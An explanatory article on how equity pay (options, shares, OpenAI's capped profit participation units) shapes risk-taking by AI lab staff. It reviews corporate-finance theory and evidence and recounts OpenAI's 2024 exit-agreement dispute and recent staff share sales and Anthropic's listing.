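# Equity pay and risk-taking at AI labs

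## Why might equity pay reward risk?

Equity pay is pay in shares, options or other claims whose value depends on that of the company granting them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, pay their staff largely in equity. Some of these staff decide whether a new AI model is safe to release, or supply the evidence for that decision. They have a financial stake in the outcome because a successful release can raise the value of their equity, while a long delay can let a rival get ahead.

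Corporate finance researchers have studied for fifty years whether pay that shares in gains more than in losses pushes managers toward risk. Their findings apply only partly to AI labs. It is important to distinguish between a payoff that rewards variance (the spread of possible outcomes around their average), a large stake in the company's success, and harm to people outside the company. An employee can face any one of these without the others, and a change in pay that addresses one may not change the others.

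### How options reward a wide spread of outcomes

A share is a fraction of the company. Someone who holds 0.1% of a company worth $10bn owns $10m, and gains or loses $1m when the company's value rises or falls by 10%. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is the company's promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met, after which it pays as a share does. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. Staff rarely receive any of these outright. The grant vests, meaning it becomes the employee's own, usually in steps over several years. OpenAI also granted profit participation units, which were claims on its future profits, instead of ordinary shares.

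The option pays max(S − K, 0), where S is the share price when the holder decides whether to use it and K is the strike price. The holder gains the difference if S is above K. Otherwise they don't buy, and they lose nothing more however far the share price falls.

A hypothetical company is certain to be worth $10bn unless it takes a gamble that would leave it worth either $1bn or $17bn, with equal chance. One employee holds 0.1% of the company in shares, and another holds options on 0.1%, with a strike price that corresponds to a company value of $10bn. The gamble would reduce the company's average value to $9bn and the shareholder's stake from $10m to $9m on average, so the shareholder has no reason to want it. The option holder does, because the options pay nothing if the company stays at $10bn, but with the gamble they pay nothing half the time and $7m the other half, or $3.5m on average.

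In finance terms, this kind of payoff is convex, meaning that it gains more from a rise in company value than it loses from an equal fall. Greater variance can therefore raise the average payoff even if the average company value stays at $10bn. If the company is equally likely to be worth $8bn or $12bn, the options pay $1m on average. If it is equally likely to be worth $4bn or $16bn, they pay $3m on average, because the better outcome pays more while the worse one still pays nothing.

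More variance does not always make an option more valuable, though textbooks often simplify the theory to that rule. Rasmusen (2007), in *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?*, restates the underlying theorem, which goes back to the economist Robert Merton. Moving probability from the middle of a distribution out to both sides, without changing the average, can't lower an option's expected payoff, but it may not raise it either. With a share at $40 and a strike price of $50, for example, extra spread among prices that all lie below $50 leaves the payoff unchanged. Variance by itself is an even poorer guide. In one of Rasmusen's examples, an asset's variance quadruples while its average stays at 8, and an option with a strike price of 11 loses all its value because the only outcome above 11 has gone. An option's value depends on the chance of ending up well above the strike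 price, which even a very volatile project may not offer.

Researchers describe the incentives in a person's holdings with two numbers, which Chesney, Stromberg and Wagner (2017), in *Managerial incentives to take asset risk*, define in dollars. Delta is the change in the person's wealth when the value of the company or its shares changes by 1%. Vega is the change when volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly return, changes by 0.01, say from 0.60 to 0.61. The standard formula for the present worth of an option comes from Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*. Applied to the invented company, with a volatility of 0.60, four years for the options to run, no interest and no company debt, it gives these figures:

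| Claim on 0.1% of a $10bn company | Delta | Vega |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $100,000 | $0 |
| Options with a strike at $10bn | about $73,000 | about $67,000 |
| Options with a strike at $1bn | about $99,000 | about $3,300 |

The bottom row describes someone who joined when the company was worth a tenth of what it is now. Their options would protect them from further losses only after the company had lost nine-tenths of its value. As Black and Scholes explain, an option far above its strike price is worth roughly the share minus a bond that pays the strike price. It is close to a share bought partly on credit, and it carries almost none of the reward for variance that people associate with options.

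### Owners, lenders and limited liability

The problem of managers spending other people's money is much older than stock options, but Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave it its modern form in *Theory of the Firm*. They start with a manager who owns the whole company and so bears the full cost of any perks. If the manager sells 5% of the shares to outsiders, a dollar of company money spent on a nicer office costs the manager only 95 cents, so the manager will spend more. This restraint on spending weakens further as the manager's stake shrinks. Jensen and Meckling suspected that lost effort mattered more than perks, because a manager with a small stake has less reason to look for profitable new ventures.

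An employee with 0.1% of an AI lab bears only $1,000 of every $1m that a bad choice costs the company. On this argument, more equity helps because the holder shares more of the company's losses as well as its gains, and this effect does not push anyone toward volatile projects.

Equity gives its holders a reason to take risks once the company has borrowed. Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody lends $100m to a firm in which the owner has invested $10,000, because the owner would want projects with a very high payoff and a very low chance of success. The owner keeps most of the winnings, while the lenders absorb most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker on borrowed money with liability limited to a small stake.

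Suppose the $10bn company owes $8bn, which leaves its shares worth $2bn. It now considers the same gamble on $1bn or $17bn. If the gamble fails, the lenders take the $1bn and the shareholders get nothing. If it succeeds, the lenders get their $8bn and the shareholders keep $9bn. The shares are now worth $4.5bn on average, a gain of $2.5bn, although the company has lost $1bn in value. The lenders' claim drops from $8bn to an average of $4.5bn, and this $3.5bn loss covers both the shareholders' gain and the company's loss. This is the general pattern in Jensen and Meckling's analysis, where the owners' gain equals the lenders' loss minus the fall in the value of the whole firm.

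A share can itself be seen as an option. Black and Scholes wrote that the lenders in effect own the company's assets and have given the shareholders an option to buy them back by repaying the debt. If the company is worth V and owes D, the shares pay max(V − D, 0), the same formula as for an option with strike price D. The payoff can't fall below zero because of limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose what they put in but owe nothing more.

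So plain shares can have vega too, and it can be large in companies with heavy debts. Chesney and colleagues calculated it for chief executives of American financial institutions, which borrow heavily. The average executive stood to gain about $3.5m from a 0.01 rise in the volatility of the firm's assets, compared with about $6m from a 1% rise in the firm's value. For many of them, a substantial part of the incentive to raise volatility came from shares. The more debt a firm has, the less stock options add to the incentive that shares already provide.

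Lenders know this and protect themselves. If they expect the owner to switch to the volatile project, they pay only what the debt is worth under that project, so the owner bears the cost. They also write conditions into the loan, such as limits on dividends and further borrowing. These defences are imperfect and expensive, but lenders can at least set terms by contract.

### Why options do not make everyone bolder

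People with most of their wealth in one company usually care about risk, unlike the hypothetical employees so far, who cared only about average payoffs. A common way to model this caution is log utility, which assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of satisfaction, and losing almost everything reduces it greatly.

Suppose an employee has log utility, $10m of shares in a company with no debt, and $1m of other wealth. The company can stay at $10bn or take a gamble with an even chance of $1bn or $21bn. The gamble's average outcome is $11bn, so investors who hold many companies would welcome it. The employee has $11m now and would end up with $2m or $22m. Under log utility, the gamble is worth the same as a certain $6.6m (the square root of 2 × 22), so the employee would refuse it. Boards have traditionally granted options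 to overcome this reluctance.

Whether options do overcome it depends on the person. The economist Stephen Ross proved in 2004 that no pay schedule makes every person more willing to take risks. He separated three effects, which Shue and Townsend (2013), in *Swinging for the Fences*, summarise in plain terms, and a short formula shows how they fit together. Write f(S) for a person's total wealth when the company is worth S, and A(w) for that person's aversion to risk at wealth w (in symbols, −u″(w)/u′(w), where u is the utility function). Wherever f rises smoothly, the person's aversion to gambles on the company's value is

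f′(S) × A(f(S)) − f″(S)/f′(S).

The subtracted term is the convexity effect. The more sharply the payoff curves upward, the more the holder likes variance. The effect is clearest for the colleague whose options have a strike price of $10bn. Those options pay nothing unless the company's value rises, so even a very risk-averse holder has nothing to lose from a gamble.

The slope f′(S) produces the magnification effect. Options tie more of a person's wealth to each movement in the share price, so a cautious person wants fewer movements. Suppose the company has grown to $20bn and faces an even chance of being worth $10bn or $42bn. The cautious employee, with $20m in shares and $1m elsewhere, accepts the gamble because it is as good as a certain $21.7m, slightly more than the $21m they have now. If the employee instead held options on 0.2% of the company with a strike at $10bn, these would also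 yield $20m if used today. Success would make the options worth $64m, compared with $42m for the shares, but failure would leave the employee with only the $1m. The gamble would then be as good as a certain $8.1m, so the same person would turn it down.

The translation effect, captured by A(f(S)), is the change in people's caution as pay makes them richer. Under log utility they become less cautious, so the employee who refused the gamble on $1bn or $21bn would accept it with more than $39.5m of other wealth. Someone whose caution grows with wealth would become more cautious instead. This is also why no pay schedule makes everyone more willing to take risks. Whatever level of wealth a schedule moves people to, one can describe a person who becomes so cautious at that level that the schedule's convexity is not enough to offset it.

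The magnification effect matters most for people who have built up large holdings and cannot spread their risk. *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* (Billings, Moon and colleagues, 2020) reviews theoretical work showing that each new option grant concentrates employees' wealth further, because they can neither sell their options nor easily hedge them. This is clearest for options already above their strike price, which add exposure to the share price with little convexity to offset it. *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (2013) similarly distinguishes vega from delta. When an action raises both the share price and its riskiness, a high vega encourages a manager to take it, while a high delta has a mixed effect on a cautious manager, who gains from the higher price but dislikes the added risk.

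Theory alone therefore can't settle how executives with options behave, and economists have had to look at what they do.

### When outsiders bear the loss

Lenders can charge a company for the risks it takes with their money. But a dangerous AI model could harm a great many people who have no contract with the company and so can't charge it for the risk.

Suppose the cautious shareholder is a risk evaluator, an employee whose job includes judging whether a model is safe to build or release. The company is again worth $10bn and has no debt, and the evaluator holds $10m in shares and $1m of other wealth. If the company releases its new model, its value has a 90% chance of rising to $14bn. Otherwise the model causes a disaster that destroys the company and does $50bn of harm to outsiders.

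The release raises the company's expected value to its owners from $10bn to $12.6bn. The evaluator has a 90% chance of ending up with $15m and a 10% chance of ending up with $1m. Under log utility, this gamble is worth as much as a certain $11.4m, which is more than the $11m the evaluator already has, so the evaluator approves the release. But the release also does an average of $5bn of harm to outsiders, and including that harm, it lowers the expected total from $10bn to $7.6bn.

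Limited liability causes the problem here by capping the evaluator's loss at the value of their shares. In the disaster, the evaluator loses $10m of shares whether the harm is $50m or $5tn. If shareholders had to pay for the harm in proportion to their holdings, the evaluator would owe $50m and would refuse the release.

Evaluators' caution about their own wealth narrows the gap between the chance of success they require and the chance that would justify the release, but doesn't close it. Someone who cared only about average wealth would approve this release at any chance of success above 71%, while the cautious evaluator requires about 88.5%. When harm to outsiders is included, the release is worth making only above 93.75%. A larger stake can help. With $100m in shares and the same $1m elsewhere, the evaluator would refuse at 90% because they would have much more to lose. But they are still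 considering only their own wealth. They would approve at a 95% chance of success, and would still approve if the harm to outsiders were ten times as large, which would make the release a terrible idea.

The example leaves out conscience, reputation, the law, and the chance that the evaluator's own family is among the people harmed, any of which might change the decision. Replacing options with shares or RSUs would have no effect here, because this evaluator holds no options, works for a company without debt, and dislikes risk.

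## Do options make managers take more risk?

Most of the evidence concerns the chief executives of large American companies, which have to publish what they pay their top managers. Researchers can estimate an executive's delta and vega from these filings and compare them with how the company invests and borrows. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006), in *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, held delta fixed, so they compared executives who stood to gain the same amount from a higher share price but different amounts from a more volatile one. Executives with higher vega ran companies that spent relatively more on research and development and less on plant and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business, and borrowed more.

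These choices tend to make a company's shares more volatile. Research may produce nothing, whereas a company can usually sell a factory. A company with one business has no other source of income if that business fails, and a company with large debts must pay its lenders even in a bad year. Options may make managers bolder, but the same pattern would appear if bold companies preferred to pay in options.

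### Risky companies also choose options

Coles and colleagues found that riskier policies led companies to give their executives higher vega and lower delta. A biotechnology company that has to take risks on new drugs, for example, has good reason to pay its chief executive in options, but it would spend heavily on research however it paid them. Coles and colleagues therefore estimated equations for pay and company policy together, allowing each to affect the other. This method can separate the two effects only if something changes pay without affecting risk in any other way. Boards rarely change pay without a reason, so such changes are hard to find.

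Managers who are more willing to take risks may also seek out riskier pay. *Managerial Attributes, Incentives, and Performance*, a later study by Coles and a co-author, finds that lasting differences between individual managers account for 60% of the explained variation in vega. Managers with persistently high vega also run riskier companies, which the study interprets as a sign that they mind risk less. If that is right, options are linked to risk partly because of which managers accept them. A company that replaced options with shares but kept the same managers might see little change in risk-taking.

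Measurement is also a problem. The formula for an option's vega includes the volatility of the share price. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang warn in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* that a study can therefore find a link between vega and volatility that has nothing to do with anyone's behaviour. Vega as researchers usually measure it also leaves out incentives from an executive's shares and from any debt the company owes the executive. A measure that includes these explains risk choices better, according to *Managerial Incentives to Increase Risk Provided by Debt, Stock, and Options*.

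### When an accounting rule made options unattractive

Until 2005, most American companies could grant options without reporting any cost. The accounting rules let them count only the amount by which the share price exceeded the strike price on the day of the grant, which was zero because nearly all companies set the two equal. A new rule, FAS 123R, then required them to report the options' estimated value. The rule changed the accounting for options but not what they paid the holder, so economists could study what happens when option pay falls for reasons unrelated to a company's appetite for risk.

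In *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) estimate that options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points on average. The companies that faced the largest accounting charges cut the most, and the cuts were generally unrelated to how much a company stood to gain from a manager taking more risk. Vega fell significantly, but delta changed little because companies gave out more restricted stock, bonuses and other long-term awards instead. If options had been driving risk, companies should have become more cautious, but Hayes and colleagues found little evidence of this in the companies' investment, borrowing or overall riskiness. They concluded that companies had favored options largely because of their favorable accounting treatment.

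In *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) object that the rule applied to every company at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. They also note that companies replaced the options with shares, which change a cautious manager's incentives too. Many of these were performance-vesting shares, which pay nothing below a target and increasing amounts above it, a convex payoff much like an option's. By 2008, nearly 40% of equity awards vested on performance. Executives may therefore have lost less of their reward for risk than the fall in option grants suggests.

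Other researchers have worked around the lack of a control group, because the rule affected some companies much more than others. In *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2015) studied oil and gas producers, which can use financial contracts to hedge against falling prices. They compared producers affected by the rule with those that had not paid their chief executives in options in 2003 and 2004, or had already chosen to report the cost. Before the rule, the affected companies hedged about 23% of their production. Afterward, they raised this share by 27 percentage points relative to the comparison companies, and their cash flow became much steadier. Delta moved similarly in both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

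This is fairly strong evidence that vega matters, though it comes from a small sample in one industry and concerns a decision that managers can reverse very quickly. Carline and colleagues tested the effect more broadly, using 1,327 companies between 1999 and 2011. They compared companies that had above-median option costs before the rule against the others. They measured the riskiness of the businesses each company was in, rather than its share price volatility. For instance, a company with half its assets in software and half in food would get the volatility of a portfolio split between specialist software and food companies.

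On this measure, risk at the more affected companies fell by 8.3 percentage points relative to the others, or about a fifth of its earlier level. Managers reduced risk by opening safer lines of business and closing riskier ones. They didn't significantly change their total spending on research, equipment or acquisitions, which may be why studies of those totals found so little. The new mix of businesses also had worse prospects, as the market value of companies in those industries was lower relative to their assets. Carline and colleagues conclude that options had been offsetting managers' caution, which was costly to shareholders.

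One reason to doubt the result is that Carline and colleagues' measure depends on the volatility of whole industries, which changed a great deal in the 2008 financial crisis. Technology companies had used options far more than others, so some of the apparent change could reflect how different industries fared. But the result held when each affected company was matched with a similar one in the same industry, so industry differences are less likely to be the whole explanation.

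Researchers also disagree about which kind of risk options encourage. Armstrong and Vashishtha's *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value* (2012) found that higher vega led managers to take more systematic risk, meaning exposure to movements in the whole market, but not more risk specific to their own company. Carline and colleagues found that both kinds of risk fell after the rule. Company-specific risk is the kind that matters for judging a decision about a new product, and the evidence on it is less consistent.

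### Option grants that rise on schedule

Shue and Townsend looked for increases in option pay that had little to do with the company's needs at the time, instead of relying on the accounting rule. Many boards set option pay for several years at once, most often two, to avoid negotiating it every year. Under a fixed-value plan, the chief executive receives options worth the same amount each year until the cycle ends. Pay tends to rise over time, so the first grant of the next cycle is usually noticeably larger.

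Shue and Townsend used the dates of an executive's past cycles to predict when the next would begin. An executive whose cycles began in 1990 and 1992, for example, would be due for a new one in 1994. They used predicted dates instead of actual ones because an executive might negotiate an early raise just as the company was about to change course. Option grants grew about 15% more in the predicted years than in other years. Since cycles ended at different times in different companies, Shue and Townsend could compare executives who were due for a new cycle with executives in the middle of one.

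Their second test added fixed-number plans, which give an executive the same number of options each year. Suppose a grant of 28,128 options is worth $1m, and the share price then rises by 20%. The next grant is worth $1.2m under a fixed-number plan but still $1m under a fixed-value plan. So when share prices rise across an industry, option pay increases more for executives on fixed-number plans than for those on fixed-value plans, without anyone having decided that it should. Shue and Townsend checked whether volatility also rose more at the companies with fixed-number plans.

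Larger option grants did increase risk-taking, and the two tests gave similar estimates. In their 2013 draft, Shue and Townsend estimated that 10% more option value raises the volatility of a company's shares by 2–6%. In the 2017 version, they estimated an increase of 2.8–4.2%, enough to raise a typical company's yearly volatility from 0.29 to about 0.30. A larger grant raises both delta and vega, so for the average chief executive in the sample, the convexity effect outweighed the magnification effect that Ross described.

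Shue and Townsend calculated in 2017 that extra debt explains about 45% of the increase in volatility, so it is a little strong to attribute the increase largely to borrowing, as both versions do. A 10% increase in option value led companies to increase their debt by about 1.3%. The source of the remaining increase in volatility is unclear because the estimated effects on investment were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

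Two findings suggest that the result isn't due to another event on the same calendar, such as a product launch. Volatility didn't rise significantly in predicted first years when the option grant stayed the same or shrank, and companies made no more product announcements in those years than in others. This makes the study the most convincing evidence that more options cause more risk-taking, at least among chief executives of large listed companies.

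The effect was three to five times larger when the new grant was large relative to the executive's existing options. It also appeared to be about twice as large in finance and high technology as elsewhere, but the sample was too small to establish this. Even if the sectors were the same, a difference of that size would appear by chance roughly three times in ten.

Extrapolating far from these figures would be a mistake. Taken literally, they imply that doubling an option grant would raise volatility from 0.29 to about 0.37, yet the volatility of large American companies stayed roughly stable while option pay grew enormously and then shrank. Shue and Townsend suggest that other pressures toward caution may have offset the effect of the options.

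### Harm to customers and workers

Extra borrowing puts lenders and shareholders at risk, but it doesn't make a product more dangerous. Even when managers respond to a real danger, they can reduce the company's risk without reducing the risk to other people. In *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013) studied companies whose chance of very large losses suddenly rose because researchers had discovered that a chemical the companies used causes cancer. Managers whose options gave them a less convex payoff did more to reduce the company's risk. Their methods included holding more cash and buying companies in other industries, which help a company survive lawsuits but don't protect the people exposed to the chemical.

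Product recalls are a more direct measure of harm. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, argued that options make chief executives favour speed and ambition over thoroughness, so more mistakes in design and production go undetected. From 2004 to 2011, they followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, a summary of the study, the companies made food, drinks and medical devices, and the recalls were in the FDA's two most serious classes. The larger the share of options in an executive's pay over two years, the more likely the company was to recall a product in the following year, and the more recalls it tended to have.

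The pay came before the recalls, so the recalls can't have caused it, but something else could have caused both. For example, a company that brings out many new devices may pay more in options and also have more products that can go wrong. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, rightly called the finding a correlation.

The link was weaker among executives who had been in the job longer, and weaker still among founders. In *Throwing caution to the wind*, the university's article about the study (Gilroy, 2015), Adam Wowak said founders were "more or less immune" and suggested that they care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Another possible explanation is that founders often own so many shares that another year's options hardly change their incentives. This would fit Shue and Townsend's finding that new grants matter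 less to executives who already hold many options, although nobody has tested it on the recall data.

*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) combined data on executive pay with official findings that companies had broken health, safety or labour laws. The data covered 1,916 companies from 2000 to 2018, for a total of 17,831 firm-years (one observation per company per year). An increase of one standard deviation in a chief executive's vega was associated with 6.7% more violations and 5.5% higher penalties. The average company had only 0.406 violations a year, so this amounts to about one more violation per company every 37 years. The figures include only violations that regulators found.

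The 6.7% figure is a correlation, although Chircop and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. They also used the accounting rule to test for causation, and found that violations became fewer and less severe after the rule reduced option pay. This supports a causal effect, but the same doubts about what replaced the options apply.

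The study's evidence on how higher vega leads to violations is plausible. Higher vega was associated with less safety-related spending and heavier workloads, both of which save money but leave workers worse off. Companies with more violations were also more profitable, so shareholders had little reason to object. The link between vega and violations was weaker where board members had fewer other commitments, presumably because they had more time to supervise the chief executive.

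### Ordinary staff and whistleblowing

Ordinary employees may be the first to notice that something is wrong at a company, but those who hold options have a reason to keep quiet, because exposing the problem would probably lower the share price.

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) looked for signs that companies exploit this. They studied 663 companies that faced lawsuits over alleged financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011. While the alleged misreporting went undiscovered, these companies granted ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. They also granted more than in their own years without violations. Fortune (2017) reported the increase during periods of alleged misreporting as 14%, well below the gap between those two averages. Among the companies accused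 of misreporting, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

Call and colleagues concluded that the options gave staff a reason to go along with the misreporting and discouraged them from speaking up. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects", and that seems fair. The data cover what companies granted and whether an allegation followed, but not why managers made the grants or whether recipients knew about the misreporting. Most employees probably knew nothing about it. A fast-growing company short of cash might both pay its staff in options and be tempted to exaggerate its profits, without trying to buy anyone's silence. Granting options is also a much less direct way to keep staff quiet than OpenAI's exit agreements, which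 put departing employees' vested equity at risk.

Some evidence suggests that options affect what ordinary staff do, as well as what they report. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when companies gave staff more options, they also did more to manage their reported profits. They did this by changing real business activities, such as the timing of spending or sales, rather than accounting estimates. The link was weaker in companies that were monitored more closely. This too is a correlation, although Holderness and colleagues found that neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it.

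Equity can also give people a reason to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that long-term shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud before it grows, so executives paid in stock should be more willing to report one. It also cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock made whistleblowing less likely. People who can sell soon may gain by staying quiet until they do, while those who must hold their shares for years are more likely to still own them when the fraud comes out.

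## What do AI lab staff hold, and what can make them lose it?

Most of the executives in these studies could sell their shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI's staff have never been able to, and Anthropic's could not until November 2026. They had to wait for their employer to arrange a sale, which gave the employer power over equity they had already earned. OpenAI used this power to stop former staff from criticising it, until journalists exposed the practice in 2024.

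### OpenAI's profit participation units

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped how much anyone could make from it. The cap applied to employees as well as investors, according to *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects public statements. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each partner in advance, and any returns above it went to the nonprofit. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to less than 10 times the money invested, apparently for new investments. Two news outlets reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

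OpenAI staff received profit participation units (PPUs), which carried no votes. OpenAI was losing money, so it had no profits to share, and in practice holders made money only through tender offers, in which investors bought units from staff. OpenAI decided when to hold a tender offer and who could take part. Staff units were reportedly capped at ten times their original value, so a grant worth $2m could bring in at most $20m.

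It is unclear whether a PPU paid out on OpenAI's whole value or only on growth above a base value. Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity* likens PPUs to profits interests, a type of claim that private companies sometimes give their staff and that often pays nothing until the company passes a set threshold. US tax rules give companies a reason to set one, because a claim generally counts as a profits interest only if it would pay nothing if the company sold everything and closed on the day of the grant. But neither the comparison nor the tax rules show what OpenAI's contracts provided.

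A base value would make the unit much more like an option. Suppose the hypothetical $10bn company grants an employee units on 0.1% of its value, with a cap that takes effect at $100bn, ten times the starting point. If V is the company's value, B the base value and C the cap, the units pay 0.1% × max(min(V, C) − B, 0).

| Company value | Shares | Capped units, no base value | Capped units, base value of $10bn |
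|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $5m | $5m | $0 |
| $10bn | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| $50bn | $50m | $50m | $40m |
| $100bn | $100m | $100m | $90m |
| $200bn | $200m | $100m | $90m |

On the day of the grant, the units in the last column can gain value but can't lose it, so their holders benefit from variance as option holders do. Without a base value, the units behave like shares until the company approaches the cap.

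Near the cap, holders have reason to avoid risk. Suppose the company has grown to $90bn and faces an even chance of being worth $60bn or $120bn. The average is still $90bn, so a shareholder who cared only about average payoffs would be indifferent. The units without a base value are worth $90m if nothing changes, but the gamble would make them worth either $60m or, because of the cap, $100m, which is $80m on average. A base value of $10bn lowers all these figures by $10m, so the gamble still lowers the average payoff by $10m. Above $100bn, holders gain nothing from further growth but can still lose from a large fall, much like a lender.

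Some of OpenAI's early staff may have reached this point. In late 2023, investors were discussing a valuation of about $90bn. At that valuation, a tenfold cap would limit the gains of anyone who received units when the company was valued below $9bn.

### Whether a cap makes staff more careful

OpenAI introduced the caps partly to make people with a financial stake less inclined to put profit ahead of the public interest. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that caps achieve this. Many investors in AI startups are large technology companies that want early access to new technology or a bigger market for their own products, and they can still get these benefits when their returns are capped. Other holders can profit through companies that do business with the startup. These objections apply mostly to investors, because a typical OpenAI researcher had no products of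 their own to promote, and many staff earned more from their units than from their salaries.

Weiss also argues that holders whose gains are capped become more averse to financial risk, and this does apply to staff. People with little left to gain are less likely to support a strategy that gives up value today for a larger but uncertain gain later. Weiss counts stricter safety standards among these strategies. The argument applies to expensive safety research that would pay off only by making the company more valuable years from now.

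The cap works less well for a release that could ruin the company. In the earlier example, the evaluator who held shares approved a release with a 10% chance of destroying the $10bn company. An evaluator whose units had already reached their cap at $10bn would gain nothing from success, so they would have a financial interest in refusing the release however small the risk. A new colleague whose units were far below the cap would have nearly the same incentives as a shareholder. The cap would therefore protect most when the decision-makers had been at the company for a long time, and even then it would do nothing about harm that didn't reduce the company's value.

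OpenAI no longer has the cap. It announced plans to change its structure in late 2024. Weiss describes a public letter from April 2025 that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plans. Altman told staff in May 2025 that everyone would hold ordinary stock, and that October the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's. If the hypothetical company were worth $200bn, removing the cap would raise the holder's payoff from $100m to $200m and give them a stake in further growth again. It would also remove the aversion to variance that the cap had created.

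### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

New employees at OpenAI signed papers that said they would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is usually a promise not to bring legal claims. The staff who spoke to Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, had not thought much about this requirement when they joined. Unvested units went back to the company, which is normal.

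The document they received on leaving went much further. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post, quotes Piper's finding that the document barred them from criticising OpenAI for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He expected this to cost him units worth about 85% of his family's net worth, by his estimate.

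Vox published its first report in May 2024, just after two of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers resigned. Altman responded that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign the exit papers. He admitted that the papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Piper's second report, a few days later, described how OpenAI had pressured departing employees. In two cases, the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. After one former employee declined to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat from cancelling his units to preventing him from selling them. Tender offers were the only way to sell, so he might have kept units worth millions of dollars on paper and never received anything for them.

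The report also cast doubt on Altman's statement. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and former vice-president of people Diane Yoon had reportedly signed documents containing the clawback provisions. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had reportedly signed the restrictive exit agreement. Executives sign many papers without reading them closely, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provisions. But the signatures make it less plausible that nobody senior had approved the provisions, and whoever wrote to individual employees about their equity must have known about them.

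OpenAI apologised and told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. OpenAI says it has never taken away anyone's vested equity and never will. This is consistent with the Vox reports, which describe threats but no cancellations. By OpenAI's account, then, Kokotajlo kept his units even though he refused to sign.

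A threat can work even if the company never carries it out. Under log utility, a 10% chance of losing 85% of one's wealth is as bad as losing 17% of it for certain. Someone in Kokotajlo's position could have signed even if they thought OpenAI would probably back down. They might have had a good case in court, because the original papers called for a release without setting out its terms. But few people would want to test that argument with most of their savings at stake, and Piper found that most former employees gave in.

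The provision, which Gizmodo and others called a clawback, did something very different from the clawbacks that companies use to discourage recklessness. Those take back pay after a bad outcome, such as a large loss or false accounts, so the person who made the decision also loses money. Under such a clawback, a risk evaluator who approved a release and sold their shares would have to return some of the money if the model then caused a disaster.

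OpenAI's terms penalised people for speaking out, regardless of whether a release had caused harm. An evaluator who had approved a disastrous model could leave, stay silent and keep every unit, while a colleague who had opposed the release and later warned the public could lose all of theirs. The threat therefore gave staff no reason to be more careful about releases, and it made it harder for outsiders to learn about any dangers staff had seen.

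### What staff hold now

OpenAI's staff have since sold a great deal of their equity. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that the company had completed at least eight sales in five years, bringing its employees more than $9bn by June 2026. The largest was in October 2025, when about 600 current and former employees sold $6.6bn, an average of $11m each. Another sale in 2026, of about $7bn, valued OpenAI at $852bn.

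OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). OpenAI's staff still depend on the company to organise sales of their shares.

Anthropic held its first staff share sale in May 2025 and another in early 2026, then listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It priced the shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). They closed at $97.17 on the first day, valuing the company at $1.27tn (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*).

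NPR and other outlets put Anthropic employees' combined equity at $232bn, or about $44m for each of the company's 5,300 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) traces this figure to the final prospectus, which lists options on 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units (RSUs) for another 1.03 billion. At $83 a share, the options cover $147bn of stock and the RSUs $85bn.

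The $232bn total overstates what staff own. They would have to pay about $5.2bn to exercise the options, before any tax. More than a third of the total was in RSUs that had not vested, which staff would own only if they stayed long enough. Former employees may also hold some of the options, which would make the average for current staff too high.

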